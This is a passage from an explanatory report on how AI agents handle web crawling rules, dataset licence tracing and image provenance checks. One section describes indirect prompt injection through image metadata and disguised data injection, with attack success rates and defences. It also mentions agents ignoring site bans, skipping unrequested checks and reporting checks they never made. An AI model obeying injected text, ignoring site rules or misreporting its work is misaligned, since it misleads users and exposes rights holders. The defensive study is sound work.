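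Whether a robots.txt file blocks a bot depends heavily on the bot's name. Among images from sites whose files mentioned GPTBot, 93% were completely off limits to it. Among images from sites whose files had a rule for all unnamed bots, that rule was a complete ban for only 3.9%. Anyone who downloads CommonPool with software that does not identify itself as an AI crawler will therefore meet few bans, even on sites that clearly object to AI training. Lee and colleagues also suspect that many sites added their bans after Common Crawl had archived their pages. If so, the dataset still directs downloaders to images whose hosts have withdrawn permission.

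### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

The difference between the rates for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User suggests that publishers see training as a separate issue from fetching pages for a user. But a quarter of news sites refuse both kinds of visit, and RSL, which publishers helped write, makes no exception for agents that act for a person.

AI developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a tool fetches a page at a user's request. By early 2026, Google and Perplexity were telling site owners that such tools generally ignore it. OpenAI said in its documentation that the rules might not apply to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its fetches, while Anthropic said that Claude-User obeyed them. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, from October 2026, promises that the company will keep respecting existing crawler controls but does not mention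 ChatGPT-User.

It is reasonable for an agent to ignore robots.txt when a user asks it to open one article, because a browser does not read the file when a person clicks on a link, and the agent is only clicking for that person. This argument is much weaker when the user asks for a home page and the agent downloads hundreds of photographs from dozens of sites. The user never chose those sites, and their servers receive the same kind of traffic as from a crawler.

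Some agents control an ordinary browser on the user's computer and do not identify themselves. A rule for ChatGPT-User will not stop them, and the publisher may not be able to distinguish them from human visitors. Such an agent would have to decide for itself which rules apply. In ScrapeBench, most agents went ahead despite a site's ban unless the user had mentioned the rules.

An agent looking for pictures loses little by obeying a rule against user-triggered bots. It loses access to about a quarter of news sites, but most of the photographs there would need a licence anyway. An agent that summarises the news for its user loses much more, so its developers have a stronger reason to argue that the rule does not apply to it.

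### When an agent ignores a signal

Most of these signals rely on cooperation. The IETF working group on AI preferences has ruled out creating technical means of enforcement. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the shared training token "window dressing" because its supporters have not promised to stop buying material from other companies' scrapers.

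Abu-Fadel also cites figures from the analytics company ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low share does not show that the companies ignored the rules, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages. The share also amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 a day for each property if they were spread evenly over about 50.

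A website can enforce its terms by blocking a bot's network addresses or by requiring a Really Simple Licensing (RSL) token before it sends a file. These measures protect only the copies on that site, so an agent blocked by a newspaper's site may still find the same photograph on a travel blog.

The legal consequences depend on what the agent does with the content. In the EU, a company that mines works despite a valid opt-out is not covered by the mining exception and may infringe copyright. Lee and colleagues say that a 2024 Hamburg court ruling made robots.txt enforceable in Germany, except against scientific research. The ruling only weakly supports this, because the court relied on the research exception to decide in favour of LAION, the non-profit that had copied a photograph for a dataset.

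Data protection law may also matter if a photograph shows recognisable hikers. In draft guidance, the European Data Protection Board tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on chatbots that retrieve pages for users. In November 2026, an Advocate General, who advises its judges, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). In his view, such retrieval is an online use of a press publication, and whether the technical copies made along the way need permission depends on the circumstances. The opinion does not bind the court. Because it concerns press publishers' rights in news articles, it would not directly settle what an agent may do with a photograph.

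If the walking company publishes the lake photograph without permission, it infringes copyright whether or not the agent obeyed robots.txt. But Lee and colleagues point out that a copyright notice makes it harder for a defendant to claim ignorance. An agent's log could have a similar effect if it shows that the agent opened the newspaper's terms, found that they reserved all rights and downloaded the picture anyway.

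## Licence labels on Hugging Face and an agent that traces them

The walking company might want a search box that can handle requests such as "an easy walk beside a lake". To build one, its agent would need a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so that software can match a customer's words with the tour descriptions. A popular choice is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which anyone can download from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Its label there is Apache-2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution.

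The model's developers declared that they trained it on 21 datasets. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report that nine of these have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms, which an Apache-2.0 label does not carry forward. They found 1,656 applications that use the model on GitHub, a website for sharing software.

Jewitt and colleagues give this as an example of licence laundering, the loss or replacement of a work's licence conditions as people copy and relabel it. A developer can do this deliberately by hiding a restriction, or accidentally by picking a familiar label without looking up the training data.

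### What an Apache-2.0 label can grant

The developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can license only their own work, so their licence label does not affect any rights the owners of the nine unlicensed datasets hold.

The label may still be lawful. Share-alike terms apply to adaptations, and it is unsettled whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that US courts have also reached different results on whether training is fair use. One court rejected that defence in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, while another accepted it for Meta on the evidence before it. The researchers therefore do not decide whether any particular dataset licence binds a model.

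The walking company's risk depends on what its agent downloads. The company never copies the 21 datasets if the agent only runs the finished model. But if the agent downloads them to train the company's own model, the company would be copying other people's material directly and would take on the risk from the nine missing licences.

### Labels without licence texts

Permissive licences such as Apache-2.0, MIT and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. In their February audit, Jewitt and colleagues tested whether the files that redistributors would need for this exist. They linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub and kept the cases in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. They then searched the likely files with ScanCode, a program that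 recognises licence texts, and counted a text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both a licence text and a notice.

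Most of the gap probably exists because users of the two websites record licences differently. GitHub users conventionally add a separate LICENSE file, while Hugging Face users usually state the licence in a metadata field on the item's description page.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text and notices, reuse may fall outside the licence and leave the user with no permission. That seems too pessimistic for cases like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A publisher who selects "Apache-2.0" has made clear which terms apply, and an agent can fetch the standard text and include it with any copy it passes on. A missing copyright notice is harder to fix because the agent would have to guess who owns the copyright.

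Few datasets and models had both a licence text and a notice, and even their notices rarely reached the next user. The researchers found the same notice downstream in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (6%).

The second figure probably overstates the number of broken licences. Many applications download the model from Hugging Face when they run, rather than including a copy. Their developers may not be redistributing the model, in which case the duty to pass on its notice would not apply to them. An agent that copies the model's files into the company's own software should keep the notice.

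### From dataset to application

In the July audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues followed the licences themselves through 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. They grouped the licences by the conditions they impose and looked for two kinds of laundering.

In unknown laundering, a work with no declared licence acquires a definite label downstream. At least one licence was undeclared in 144,631 chains (62.3%). When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had a definite label in 88.8% of cases. Conversely, about a quarter of the chains with a licensed model ended in an application without any licence.

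In category laundering, one kind of licence replaces another. Of the 87,639 chains where all three items had a licence, the researchers found that 37.5% dropped at least one kind along the way. Share-alike terms applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains and still applied to the application in 739 of those (4.7%). Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of chains, but each category that restricts reuse survived in fewer than 7%.

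Licence conditions disappeared at different stages. Licences written specially for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, were kept in 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but in only 4.2% of those from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use the model do not carry its licence forward.

### What the chain percentages count

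A few popular datasets and models appear in a great many chains. If every dataset behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2 stayed in the sample, that one model produced 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Its nine unlicensed datasets would account for 14,904 of the 144,631 chains with an undeclared licence. More generally, Jewitt and colleagues report that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the unknown laundering between datasets and models. An agent that picks a model at random therefore does not face a 62.3% chance of an unlicensed source, but agents tend to pick popular models, where the problem is concentrated.

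The 95.1% survival rate of permissive licences is also less reassuring than it looks. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 91.1% of the licences on applications at the end of such chains were permissive. If developers ignored the dataset's licence and chose a label out of habit, permissive licences would still appear to survive about nine times in ten.

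The low survival rate of other licences is better read as a measure of lost information, because a developer who sees only the last label cannot tell that there were earlier conditions to consider. It does not show that more than 93% of the applications broke a licence. The audit tests whether the same kind of label reappears, which the law does not always require. An application can use a model trained on Wikipedia without being an adaptation of Wikipedia, and a licence for an AI model may let developers choose another licence for their own code if they include the model's terms.

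The researchers also count vague entries such as "other" as "undeclared", along with empty ones, and acknowledge that this may overstate the number of missing licences. They count ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs that 243 models and 1,709 applications depend on, as unlicensed, but the terms of access on ImageNet's website limit use to non-commercial research and education. An agent that read only the Hugging Face label would miss this restriction, which it could find by tracing the dataset back to its origin.

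Both audits cover a small, visible part of Hugging Face. Only 7.1% of its models declare their training datasets, and the researchers searched for applications only on GitHub. Both samples over-represent items that other people had liked or used. The February audit covered only three permissive licences and searched selected files instead of whole repositories. In a check of 1,089 repositories, searching only selected files missed all the licences in 6.4% of them, which is too few to explain a gap of 96%. The July audit dropped 12.2% of its candidate chains because they contained licence names it could not classify. Developers who declare their training data may be more careful than the rest, or just more open about the same habits, so it is unknown whether the other 93% of models would look better or worse.

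### Books3

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label even though the rights holders had given no permission. Jewitt and colleagues report that developers then used it to train models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA, and released those models under their own terms. A user who read only those terms would not have known that the training data included pirated books.

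In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US federal court later held that training on books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

The case is a reason to check where data came from, because the liability arose from how the company obtained the books. It is much less informative about someone who only runs a finished model. Jewitt and colleagues warn that downstream applications inherit a risk of takedowns and relicensing, but the developer in this case had held the copies itself.

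### How AutoCompliance follows the sources

Checking 21 datasets by hand is slow, and each may draw on other datasets. LG AI Research, part of the South Korean company LG, built an agent called AutoCompliance to do this work. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent works and how well it performed. LG publishes the agent's assessments in a database called NEXUS.

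*Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoCompliance, an agent that is given a link to a dataset. It has three modules, which handle navigation, extract information and assign scores. Each module is a version of LG's own language model with different further training.

1. The navigation module uses the dataset's name and type to find web pages and licence documents about it.
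2. The extraction module reads those pages and collects the full licence terms and the names and addresses of the dataset's sources.
3. Each source becomes a new task. The agent repeats the first two steps for it, then for the source's own sources, until it finds no more. It stores the results so that it does not examine the same source twice.
4. The scoring module, which LG trained on examples labelled by people, reads the terms and scores each item from 1 to 5 on a list of risk criteria.

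The search also covers sources that aren't datasets. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* lists six types of source, including software, AI models, websites that supply content, and vague descriptions such as a collection of books from unnamed websites. AI models are included because the terms for models such as GPT and Llama restrict the use of their answers to develop competing models. A dataset of such answers can therefore be restricted even if its creators wrote every question themselves.

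AutoCompliance reconstructs the history of a whole dataset from whatever its creators have published, whereas a registry such as CommonsDB returns a supplier's declaration about a work.

### From 18 criteria to a risk class

The 18 criteria cover the licence, limits on time and territory, personal data, and other legal risks such as known lawsuits. The risk of disputes over an AI model's output has the largest weight, at 15%. Known disputes and the right to modify the data each have 10%.

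Let *s*ᵢ(*d*) be the score of dataset *d* on criterion *i*, and *w*ᵢ the weight of that criterion. The dataset's individual score is the weighted average

*S*(*d*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ(*d*) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

For the aggregate score, AutoCompliance looks at the dataset and all its direct and indirect sources, and takes the lowest score that any of them received on each criterion. If *m*ᵢ is that lowest score, then

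*A*(*d*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

LG converts the scores into seven risk classes.

| Classes | Lowest score for each class | What LG considers the data suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| A-1, A-2, A-3 | 4.90, 4.57, 4.22 | Generally commercial use |
| B-1, B-2 | 3.73, 3.51 | Internal research |
| C-1, C-2 | 3.18, no minimum | No use |

Some findings limit the class regardless of the average. Whether there is a licence to use the data determines which classes are available, although it has no weight in the formula. The class is C-2 if the terms explicitly forbid the use or if the data probably contains personal information.

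UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and AI-written answers for training chat models, scores 4.51 on its own. That is between 4.22 and 4.57, which puts it in class A-3. When Kim and colleagues included its sources, it fell to C-2, the worst class.

This could happen in two ways. The lowest scores among the dataset's sources could bring the weighted average down from 4.51 to below 3.18, or a single source could be enough by itself if its terms forbid the use or it contains personal data. Kim and colleagues do not publish most of the scores behind the 4.51, so a reader cannot recalculate it. For an agent, the reason matters more than the class, because it might be able to remove the part of the dataset that came from one forbidden source but could do little about moderate doubts across all of them.

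### 605 of 2,852 datasets

Kim and colleagues ran AutoCompliance on 3,612 datasets, most of them the most downloaded on Hugging Face. The agent examined 17,429 items, including the sources it found. Of the original datasets, 57.8% had at least one source, and the longest chain of sources had 16 steps.

Judged by their own terms, 2,852 of the datasets appeared suitable for commercial use. Once the agent counted their sources, 605 remained, or 21%.

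Not all of the other 2,247 datasets contained forbidden material. The agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, and a manual review found that most of the rest had no licence information online. Under LG AI Research's *Legal Framework*, data with an unknown licence can be rated B-1 at best, so one undocumented source is enough to move a dataset out of class A, even if the source's owner would have given permission. This is a cautious rule for a company about to train a commercial model, but it means the 21% counts datasets with a clean, documented history and does not estimate how many would be lawful to use.

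A class A label can also make data seem more permissively licensed than it is. Kim and colleagues describe class A as generally commercially viable, but LG's framework allows data licensed explicitly for internal research to receive A-2 or A-3. An agent choosing data for a business should read the licence terms in the record before relying on an A-2 or A-3 label.

### How accurate and how cheap it is

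To test the agent, Kim and colleagues drew 216 datasets at random from the 1,000 most downloaded. Five legal experts searched for the sources and licence terms, then discussed their findings until they agreed on an answer for each dataset. The researchers compared these answers with those of AutoCompliance, two general AI services with web access, and five lawyers who had divided the datasets among themselves.

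| | Accuracy on sources | Accuracy on licence terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.0% | 95.8% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyers | 64.2% | 87.7% | 40 minutes | $207 |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.2% | 22.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.0% | 39.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The accuracy figure divides the number of correct answers by the number of different items in the submitted and correct lists combined. If a dataset has five sources and the agent finds four but adds a wrong one, the lists contain six different items and the score is 4/6, or 67%, although the agent missed only one source in five. The shortfalls of 19% for AutoCompliance and 36% for the lawyers include wrong additions as well as missed sources, so they are upper limits on the average share of sources each missed.

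AutoCompliance is probably better than a lawyer working alone at this particular search. It is not necessarily better than a team, because the test treated a team's agreed answers as correct, so if the agent found a source that the whole team had overlooked, it would count as an error. The comparison with general AI services is out of date because it used versions from September 2024. Each service also had to answer from a single prompt.

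The share of sources the agent misses grows with each level. If it finds 81% of the sources at each level and its mistakes are independent, it will reach about 66% of those two levels down and 53% of those three levels down. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread through the hierarchy this way.

AutoCompliance is fast and cheap enough to change what an agent can reasonably check. At the quoted rates, checking the 21 datasets behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would take about 19 minutes and $6, compared with 14 hours and $4,347 for a lawyer. Neither estimate includes the datasets' own sources. The AutoCompliance rate of $0.29 per dataset covers only computer rental, assuming the computer is never idle. Results reviewed by a lawyer cost more. LG AI Research says lawyers also check the results in NEXUS, but that it still cannot guarantee their accuracy.

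The test measured how well the agent finds documents. It did not measure whether lawyers would give a dataset the same risk class.

### Where the risk class can mislead

LG chose the criteria, weights and thresholds as a company that trains AI models and sells services based on them. A dispute lowers a dataset's score according to the amount claimed in Korean won, and several criteria concern how long and where a company may offer its AI service. These criteria make sense for LG, but most are irrelevant to a walking company that wants to publish one photograph from a dataset. That photograph might be free to use under CC BY even if the dataset as a whole is in class C-2. LG describes the classes as a reference that may vary with the country and the application.

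Taking the lowest score on each criterion can also make a dataset look worse than any of its sources. Suppose that only three criteria counted, with LG's weights of 10 for the right to modify, 8 for how the data was collected and 10 for known disputes. Suppose also that a dataset combined two sources, one that forbids changes and one that is the subject of a large lawsuit.

| | Right to modify | Collection | Known disputes | Weighted average | Class |
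|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | A-1 |
| Source that forbids changes | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.57 | B-2 |
| Source with a lawsuit | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.57 | B-2 |
| Lowest scores combined | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.14 | C-2 |

This makes some sense, because a person who uses the whole dataset takes on both problems. But the formula doesn't account for how much of the dataset came from each source. Ten records from the source with the lawsuit would lower the class as much as ten million. Adding a source can never improve the result, so a source the agent adds by mistake may make the dataset look worse than it is, and one it misses may make it look better.

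Kim and colleagues also point out that the system treats all the information it collects as equally certain. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to improve on this. Its agents map how datasets for training language models derive from one another, and record a confidence level and the supporting text for every link. They discard links in which the supposed source is newer than the dataset, and send doubtful ones to a person. A licence tracer could use the same method to show which source lowered a dataset's class, along with the confidence level for that link.

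### Later use and other systems

No independent test of AutoCompliance appears to have been published. IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* reports that it is 81% accurate and 45 times as fast as human review, but these are LG's original results. LG AI Research says in *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, a report on its work in 2025, that it used the system, now called EXAONE NEXUS, to track legal risks in training data. Lee (2026), in *Legal risks in AI training data drove LG to build data-governance system*, reports from a conference in Seoul that such risks motivated LG's approach to developing its own language model. LG evidently finds the system useful, but LG's internal use does not show how often the risk classes are right.

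Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, built a similar system called LiAgent, which reads licences and records what each one allows, forbids or requires. It reports a conflict when, for example, a model's licence forbids something that is allowed by the licence of an application that uses the model. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those. The other 49 reports may still be correct, since many developers may not have answered.

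Wang and colleagues found a conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied. Other studies give different rates, and much of the difference comes from what they count. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* that 55.46% of models have compliance risks or missing or contradictory metadata. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. LiAgent's strict rule treats an MIT-licensed application with an Apache-2.0 model as a conflict, though many developers consider this combination harmless if they keep the notices. An agent that rejected everything such a tool flags would lose much of the software it could lawfully use.

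Developers could fix many of the conflicts simply by choosing a different licence label for their application. Jewitt and colleagues also built a set of rules to look for a licence compatible with everything an application uses, and they found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicting applications.

None of these systems can trace a source that a dataset's creators left out of their documentation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own agents, and it also applies to AutoCompliance, because both start from what people have written about the data. Comparing the data itself can sometimes confirm a connection. Li and colleagues found 811 of the 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, in UltraFeedback. They also found 38% of the questions from another test in a mathematics dataset called Caco-1.3M, which the questions had reached through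 two intermediate datasets. But the investigator needs a copy of the suspected source to make such a comparison, and if nobody admits to having used a pirated collection, an agent has no name to look up.

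## Provenance checks packaged as tools for agents

*is-it-ai-mcp* (Lum, 2026) explains that software turns an attached image into pixels before an AI model receives it, so the model never gets the file's metadata, including any Content Credential. To read the Content Credential in the lake photograph, the walking company's agent needs a tool that opens the file itself.

### What was available in 2026

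Most of these tools are MCP servers, small programs that give an agent extra functions through the Model Context Protocol. Lum's server reads the credential in an image on the user's computer. Three others share the name c2pa-mcp, so the log should record which one the agent used.

- c2paviewer's *c2pa-mcp* reports faults in a file's earlier versions separately from faults in the file itself.
- *c2pa-mcp* 0.2.0, written in the programming language Rust, downloads its trust lists when it starts. Without a network connection, it carries on without them and writes a warning to its own log. An agent that never sees this log could mistake a network failure for an unknown signer.
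- Wooding's *c2pa-mcp* (2026) has one function that repeats what a file claims and another that validates it. Its online check for revoked certificates, which the Nikon image called for, is optional.

OpenAI runs a checking service for files that may come from its own models. OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide shows a sample result in which the service finds a credential but no watermark in an image. The service reports "not_detected" for any credential that OpenAI did not issue, so a correctly signed camera photograph gets that result. An agent has to read a second field, validation_state, to learn that the photograph has a credential.

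Cloudflare's version runs inside the web page. It uses WebMCP, an experimental browser standard that lets a website offer tools to a visitor's agent. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* announces a preview that adds such tools to any site on Cloudflare whose owner turns it on. One tool lists the images on a page that have credentials, and another shows a single image's full record. Neither checks the signature. Rowe writes that every result is therefore marked "signatureVerified: false", but his sample list of images omits this mark and gives the signer as Adobe.

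The website being checked also supplies the tool that checks it. Another site could offer a tool with the same name that returns any result the site's owner chooses, so an agent should use its own validator when it visits an unfamiliar travel blog.

Cloudflare's demonstration page, *Content Credentials, read by the browser agent*, shows six AI-generated images, three of them signed. One of the unsigned images is a photorealistic mountain lake at dawn. An agent that scans the page finds no credential on this image, but most genuine photographs have none either. The three signed images use a certificate made for the demonstration, which a validator would report as coming from an unknown issuer.

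Digimarc, a company that sells watermarking technology, aims its product at businesses that run many agents. In May, Digimarc (2026) announced an MCP server for early partners, and in June it added connections to five agent platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's. The company claims its service checks signatures, linked records and watermarks, and returns a "trust verdict" instead of a pass or fail. It also claims the service signs what an agent produces and keeps an unalterable history of each file. Signing could help the walking company after it crops the lake photograph. But Digimarc's *Agentic Trust* page describes a solution the company is still creating, and offers access through a contact form.

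None of these suppliers gives an error rate in its documentation or announcements. Lum's project includes signed, altered and stripped test files with known answers, which can show that the program works as designed but not how often it fails on files from the web.

### One call and who wrote the answer

Suppose the agent calls Lum's check_image_provenance on the lake photograph. The only input is the file's location on disk. The values below are invented, but the fields come from Lum's documentation.

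| Field | Value | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| validation_state | Valid | The validator |
| verified | true | The validator |
| failure_codes | None | The validator |
| verdict | NO_AI_DECLARED | The server, from what the file declares |
| reason | capture-source-type | The server, from what the file declares |
| what_this_does_not_mean | A warning against overreading the verdict | The server |
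| source_types | Camera capture | The file's maker, from a fixed list |
| watermark_declared | false | The file's maker, as yes or no |
| signer | Lakeside Editor | The file's maker, in free text |
| claim_generator | Lakeside Editor 4.1 | The file's maker, in free text |
| signed_at | A date and time | The file's maker, in free text |

The validator supplies only the first three values. Once the signature has passed, the verdict just repeats the maker's statement that a camera took the picture, although it looks like a finding.

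Nemecek and colleagues made their misleading files by omitting the source type from the credential. Lum's server returns UNKNOWN for such a credential.

No field contains a licence or a copyright owner.

### Text that tries to steer the agent

The free-text fields are a security risk because a file's maker can write anything in them, including text addressed to the agent. The model receives this text along with the user's request, in a field whose name suggests that someone has verified the contents.

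Lum's server removes control characters from these fields, limits their length and puts each one between markers that label it as untrusted data. The markers contain a random string that the file's maker could not have known. Otherwise, the maker could include a copy of the closing marker in a field, and the text after it would appear to come from the server.

Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model receives instructions and retrieved content as one stream of text. Markers and warnings therefore make an attack harder but do not remove the weakness.

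Hidden instructions are already on the web, but they are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,400 cases, most of them from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses. About 70% were in places that a browser does not display, such as page metadata. In tests, models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. The study covered web pages and server responses, so it doesn't show how common hidden instructions are inside image files.

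Claims of copyright restrictions appeared in 2,051 of these instructions. An agent should not obey these instructions, but it should treat them as evidence that an owner objects to reuse.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 13 models, in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. However, *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. Stricter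 instructions were the best single defence, but their effect on the agent's normal work varied.

False data can do as much damage as hidden instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised attacker-written text as trusted metadata, such as an author's name. Hidden instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the best agent defences they tested, while disguised data succeeded up to 50% of the time. An agent that accepts a false name for a work's owner will credit or pay the wrong person while still following its user's instructions.

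It is probably safest to keep free text out of the decision. Ordinary software can apply a rule to the validator's codes and the fixed-list values, and the model can use the names only as leads for further searches.

The c2paviewer server can open files anywhere on the computer, so its documentation recommends restricting it to one folder in case hidden text leads the model to open private files.

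### Three ways to build in the check

The simplest design gives the agent a tool and lets it decide when to use it. The check is fast. According to its developer, noga7's *MCP Content Credentials Server* takes about 150 milliseconds to read an embedded credential, or 600 to look for a watermark as well. But under the description of its *read_credentials_file* tool, the model should call it when a user asks questions such as "who made this". A user who asks for a home page has not asked such a question, and the agents in Copyright-Bench often skipped a check that nobody had requested. This design rejects little lawful material, but the company bears the risk of every skipped check.

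In the second design, software checks each file before it is used, whatever the model decides. Wooding's program supports both designs. When run from the command line, it returns an error code for an invalid credential, and a script can use that code to stop the job. Through MCP, the agent gets an ordinary result containing "valid: false" and can carry on.

How much usable content an enforced check excludes depends on its rule. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, puts credential and watermark checks at the perimeter, where they reject unauthenticated input before it reaches the agent. That can work for a factory that controls its own cameras, but on the open web it would exclude nearly everything. Lum scanned 401 images and found credentials in 14, so a rule requiring credentials would have rejected the other 387 (96.5%), including any that were free to use. OpenAI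 had signed all 14, so the rule would probably have left only AI-generated images.

A better rule for reuse would require evidence of permission. The software could refuse to copy a picture into the website's folder until it had a recognised licence code, a saved copy of the page that grants the licence and a credit line if the licence requires one. This would stop an agent from skipping the check, but not from accepting a false label. It would also reject pictures the company may lawfully use if the permission exists only in prose or in the company's own records, such as a government photograph without a label or a stock photograph the company has bought.

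In the third design, a person decides when evidence is missing or conflicting. OpenAI recommends human review for high-stakes decisions. A person can phone a photographer or find an old invoice. But if a web design firm checked 10,000 pictures and spent two minutes on each one without a credential, the work would take about 320 hours at Lum's rate. A reviewer who saw thousands of identical warnings would also probably start approving them without reading.

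For most websites, it makes more sense to combine software, an agent and human review. Software runs the quick checks on every file and blocks those without evidence of permission. The agent then looks for replacements, and a person decides only when the company particularly wants a picture whose evidence conflicts. If 500 of the 10,000 pictures (5%) needed a person's decision, the review would take about 17 hours.

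### The lake photograph from start to finish

In this invented run, the walking company particularly wants the photograph from the travel blog. The agent works in the following order.

1. **Page and terms.** The software saves the full-size file and a copy of the page. The blog's terms and robots.txt allow the download. A footer says that all photographs are under CC BY 4.0 and that the photographers have agreed.
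2. **Rights fields.** The file names Mara Lind as its creator but has no licence link.
3. **Credential.** c2paviewer's server returns "trusted" for the file, which an editing program signed. It also reports that the signature on an earlier version, the camera original, does not match.
4. **AI signals.** OpenAI's service finds neither an OpenAI credential nor a watermark it recognises, which does not rule out another company's model.
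5. **Reverse image search.** TinEye finds a larger copy on Lind's own website, where she reserves all rights.
6. **Registry.** CommonsDB has no match.

Under C2PA's rules, a fault in an earlier version of a file does not change the verdict on the current one, so "trusted" is the correct result for this credential. The agent can report that the file has not changed since the editing program signed it, but not that a camera took the picture. Lind's website is better evidence of who the photographer is.

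The conflict over the licence matters more. The blogger may have applied the CC BY label without asking, or Lind may have released the picture under CC BY, an irrevocable licence, and changed her website later. The agent looks for an archived copy of Lind's page and finds none.

The software therefore keeps the picture out of the website's folder, and the agent sends the company's owner the two pages and a short explanation. The owner emails Lind to ask for permission and, in the meantime, uses a museum's CC0 picture that has passed the same checks. If Lind did once release her photograph under CC BY, the company has given up a picture it could lawfully have used. An agent that stopped after the first step would have relied on the blogger's claim and published the photograph, and a gate that accepted any trusted credential together with a licence label would have let it through.

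To catch invented checks like Copilot's, the software that runs the tools writes the log and compares the agent's final summary with it.

| Statement | Evidence saved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The blog labels the picture CC BY 4.0 | Copy of the page | Check made |
| The photographer agreed to the label | The blog's footer | Reported by the blogger |
| The file is unchanged since the editing program signed it | Validator's response | Check made |
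| A camera took the picture | Statement in the credential | Reported by the file's maker |
| Lind's website reserves all rights | Copy of the page | Check made |
| CommonsDB has no match | Query and response | Check made |
| US Copyright Office records show no registration | None | Reported by the agent, with no request in the log |

If Lind later made a claim, she would have to trust that the company's log was complete. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that such a record is only as trustworthy as whoever kept it. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes signing a receipt for each decision about a tool call so that outsiders could check whether the receipt had been changed. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the decision and the time, but omits the raw request to protect privacy. A receipt could help show when the software allowed a TinEye search, but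 the company would still need its saved pages to show which photograph the agent searched for and what it found.
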